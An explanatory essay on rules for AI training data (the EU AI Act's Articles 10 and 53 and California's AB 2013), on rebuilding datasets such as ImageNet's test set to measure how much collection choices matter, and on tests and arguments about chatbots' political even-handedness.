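Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act, one of the Act's two main rules on training data, covers "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring. Their developers must manage and examine their data, including where the data came from, how people labelled and cleaned them, and what the developers assume the data measure. They must also look for harmful biases and gaps. The datasets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. These requirements address two of the four senses of neutrality: representing a population and being correct by a definition. They don't require labels to be independent of who assigned them, or even-handed between contested views.

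These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July to delay them. *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*, a summary by the law firm Loyens & Loeff, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products that have their own safety laws. The amendment also added Article 4a, which lets developers use sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias in high-risk systems (text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*).

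The second rule, Article 53, covers general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. Since August 2025, developers of new models have had to publish a summary of the training content on an official form. Developers of older models have until August 2027 to do so. Examples include Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's for GPT-6 Astra.

California's training-data act, AB 2013, has applied since 1 January 2026 to generative AI that Californians can use. Developers must post a high-level summary of their datasets on their websites.

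| Rule | What it reveals | What it leaves hidden |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 10 | Origins, labelling, assumptions and checks for bias, for regulators | Most of this, from the public |
| AI Act, training-content summary | Kinds of source, rough sizes and the most heavily used websites | Individual items, and who labelled or compared answers |
| California's act | Sources, types of label, cleaning, and whether there are personal or copyrighted data | The labellers' instructions, pay and disagreements |

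All three rules apply to developers of AI systems and models, so they would not normally cover an MRI collection that a university posts for research. A chatbot's developer could also comply with both disclosure rules without publishing the instructions it gave to the people who compared answers, although those instructions can shape the chatbot's behaviour as much as the choice of websites does.

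### Building the dataset twice

A dataset's documentation shows the choices its makers made, but not how much those choices mattered. Researchers can test this by building the dataset a second way that is just as defensible and comparing the results.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues repeated the collection of ImageNet's test set, following the published procedure as closely as they could. They took new photographs from the website Flickr, one of the original sources, and online workers again picked out the pictures that fitted each class. The researchers recorded the share of workers who picked each picture, and did the same for some of the original test pictures. They then built three new test sets, each with 10,000 pictures, ten per class, and ran existing models on them.

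| How they chose the new pictures | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| To match the share of workers who picked the original pictures | About 12 points lower |
| At least 70 per cent of workers picked the picture | About 3 points lower |
| The pictures that most workers picked | About 2 points higher |

All three sets came from the same website and used the same classes, so the large differences come from how the researchers selected the pictures. The ranking of the models changed much less, and models that did better on the old test generally did better on the new ones. ImageNet's scores therefore ranked the models fairly well but poorly predicted how often a model would be right on new pictures.

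The first rule was meant to reproduce the original test, so its 12-point drop was puzzling. In 2020 Logan Engstrom and colleagues traced most of it to a flaw in the matching. Only a few workers had judged each picture, so some pictures got a high share by luck. The new candidates were less clear on average than ImageNet's pictures, so more of those that appeared to match had got their high share this way. After correcting for this, Engstrom and colleagues estimated that only about 4 points of the drop remained unexplained. The original and new tests differed in difficulty even though their makers had followed nearly the same written procedure.

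Recht and colleagues rebuilt only the test data. To see how a choice affects a trained model, developers have to rebuild the training data too, as in the experiment with five screen layouts for the same tweets. A forum could do it like this:

1. Choose one disputed decision, such as whether mockery of a religion is hateful, and label the same posts under both rulings.
2. Train one filter on each version, with the same method and settings.
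3. Run both filters on the same 1,000 new posts, and count the posts on which they differ.
4. Train a second filter on the first version with a different random starting point, and count again. This shows how much two filters differ by chance.
5. Read the posts on which the first two filters differ.

If the two rulings lead to different decisions on 60 posts, and the repeat run leads to different decisions on only 20, the ruling has an effect well beyond chance. Each filter might still score 92 per cent against test labels made under its own ruling, so someone who compared only the scores would miss this effect. If most of the 60 posts mock a religion, the moderators know which members the ruling affects.

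Choosing what to vary is a judgment, and the comparison can't reveal a mistake that both versions share, such as a misread dialect. A small difference therefore shows only that the result doesn't depend much on the tested decision.

### Rules and tests for political even-handedness

Chatbots give opinions and summaries on political questions, so people also want to know whether they favour one side. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on the language models that US agencies buy. It says models should be "truth-seeking", which includes accuracy and acknowledging uncertainty, and ideologically neutral. Developers should not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write these principles into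 their contracts and to ask suppliers for documents such as a description of the model and its acceptable uses.

The order itself makes a political choice by naming diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma. Supporters of those policies regard them as ordinary fairness. A supplier takes a side in that dispute whether it follows the order's example or rejects it.

AI companies test for slant by varying the wording of a question and comparing the answers. In October 2025 OpenAI described a test of about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranged from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. An AI grader checked the answers for five faults, such as giving a personal political opinion or covering only one side. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30 per cent less bias than earlier ones. It also estimated that fewer than 0.01 per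 cent of ChatGPT's answers showed signs of political bias. Most chats have nothing to do with politics, so that figure is little evidence of how often bias appears in the ones that do.

In a different test, published in November 2025, Anthropic gave each model 1,350 pairs of opposite requests, such as an essay for a policy and an essay against it, and used a Claude model to judge whether the two answers were equally helpful. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94 per cent for even-handedness, GPT-5 89 per cent, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 97 per cent. Anthropic acknowledged that the test focused on American politics and on single questions instead of long conversations.

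Outside researchers have found more slant. In 2025, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked more than 10,000 Americans to judge 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. People thought nearly all the models leaned left, and Democrats often agreed. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, people saw less slant.

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, tested whether four models answered each kind of question in a suitable way. They wanted direct answers about how to vote and about universal rights, refusals for harmful requests, and either several viewpoints or an openly labelled one on disputed policies. GPT-4o came closest, giving several viewpoints in 99 per cent of its answers on disputed policies. On the same topics, the Chinese model R1 took a side without saying so in 21 per cent of its answers, and Llama 3.3 did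 so in 8 per cent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was marked down for giving several viewpoints in 69 per cent of its answers on universal rights. GPT-4o graded the answers, including its own, and agreed with human checkers on only 75 per cent of a small sample.

These tests disagree partly because each has its own standard.

| Test | When a model counts as even-handed | Choices in the test |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its answers stay balanced when the question is slanted | Which five faults count, and what a balanced answer looks like |
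| Anthropic | It helps equally with opposite requests | Which requests are opposites, and which topics to include |
| Westwood and colleagues | Readers see no slant | Which readers to ask, and whether to count accurate answers that seem slanted |
| Fisher and colleagues | It answers each kind of question in the way the researchers chose | Which questions are open to dispute |

All the models in these tests are now old, so the scores don't apply to today's chatbots. Anyone who runs such a test on a newer model still has to make the same choices.

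### Whether neutrality has to be perfect

Fisher and colleagues argue that no model can be fully neutral in politics. No point between left and right is neutral, because moderate views are a political position too. Saying nothing tends to help whichever side is already stronger. Even the wish to be neutral rests on values such as tolerance, which not everyone shares. No one can fully check for neutrality either, since the effects of an answer are uncertain and a developer's intentions are hidden. A model whose answers vary may also be balanced on average but biased in a particular reply.

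Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, they hold that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", so they don't conclude that developers should give up on it. They describe eight ways to get closer to it, and the table shows how each applies when a user asks whether the minimum wage should rise.

| Approach | What happens | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The chatbot declines to answer | The user learns nothing |
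| Avoidance | It gives a related fact, such as the current rate | The fact may look like an endorsement |
| Several viewpoints | It sets out the reasonable positions | Someone must decide which are reasonable |
| Labelled answer | It takes a side and says so | The answer can still sway the user |
| Same answer for everyone | It ignores who is asking | The answer can still be slanted |
| Matching the user | It reflects the user's own politics | It may reinforce the user's existing views |
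| Disclosure | The developer publishes the model's known leanings | Users who know about a bias can still be swayed |
| A variety of models | Users choose among chatbots with different leanings | Few people will compare them |

Some of these approaches conflict. A chatbot that gives everyone the same answer can't also match each user's politics, so a developer who promises neutrality has to say which kind. Fisher and colleagues suggest disclosing a model's leanings on a label like those on food. The label would list the leanings separately for each country, along with their likely sources, such as the make-up of the team that compared answers.

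The argument that perfection is impossible has less force against a limited standard. The lack of a neutral midpoint is a serious problem for a test that places answers on a left-to-right scale. It is less serious for Anthropic's method, because a model can write equally good essays for and against a higher minimum wage even if no one knows where the midpoint lies. People who want to abolish the minimum wage may still object that neither essay represents them. But a buyer can state which topics and countries matter, which pairs of requests a model must treat alike, and how large a difference is acceptable. Suppliers can then pass or fail that standard, and critics can dispute particular pairs of requests.

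Such a standard also needs a rule for questions on which the evidence favours one answer. Fisher and colleagues give "Is climate change caused by human activity?" as a hard case for choosing an approach. Equally persuasive essays for and against would pass a test of equal treatment but mislead readers, because the evidence overwhelmingly points to human activity. The buyer therefore has to list the questions on which accuracy comes before balance, and should publish the list so that people who disagree can object.
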